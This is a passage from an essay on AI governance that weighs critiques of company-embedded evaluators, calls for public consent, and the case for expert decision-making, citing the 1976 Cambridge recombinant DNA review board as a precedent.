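Karpf objects to letting Amodei and other company leaders set the pace, and he criticizes Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks accept them only because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

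This objection is strong against evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, but weaker against evaluators in general. A law could make AI companies pay a levy to a public body that hires the evaluators, and could bar those evaluators from joining the companies for a few years afterwards. The White House accord provides for nothing like this. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or punish breaches.

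Other critics think company leaders have no right to decide, however good their evaluators are. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Marcus similarly complains that the public lacks a say. Amodei, whom Lovely quotes, answers that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely thinks a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people.

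Most companies do not ask the public before launching a product, and few people think they should. The case for asking is stronger when a product endangers people who never chose to use it, as leaded petrol did. Frontier AI companies themselves say their technology could do this on a far larger scale.

Public control of AI may not slow its development. American voters elected Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the public doesn't favor caution, people who want a legitimate decision about AI will no longer be allies of those who want a cautious one.

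One can also argue for leaving the decision to people with technical knowledge. AI changes quickly, much of the evidence is inside the companies, and the trouble over the ban bill's definitions shows how easily a law can cover more than its supporters intended. Lawfare recommends a moderate version, in which policymakers consider the views of a technically informed leader like Amodei but remain sceptical because of his large financial stake.

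The stronger version, that only experts should decide, confuses technical questions with questions about what risks are acceptable. Engineers know best how likely a safeguard is to fail, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept in return for new medicines. The claim is also convenient for those who make it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who say both that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. People who accept both statements have no reason to vote on the matter.

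Ordinary people have made good judgments about a technical danger before. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It then appointed a board of residents, none of them specialists, to judge whether the work was safe enough. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended that the experiments go ahead under the federal rules with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in early 1977, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

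The board relied on experts for the facts and made its own judgement about the risk. But it had advantages that are hard to reproduce with AI. The experiments could wait a few months, the laboratories were in the same city as the people they might endanger, and those people could vote out the council. An American AI system can put people at risk in Brazil or Kenya, who have no vote in the United States. Görgen observes that governments in the global South are watching rather than taking part, so even a perfectly democratic American decision would leave out most of the people it affected.
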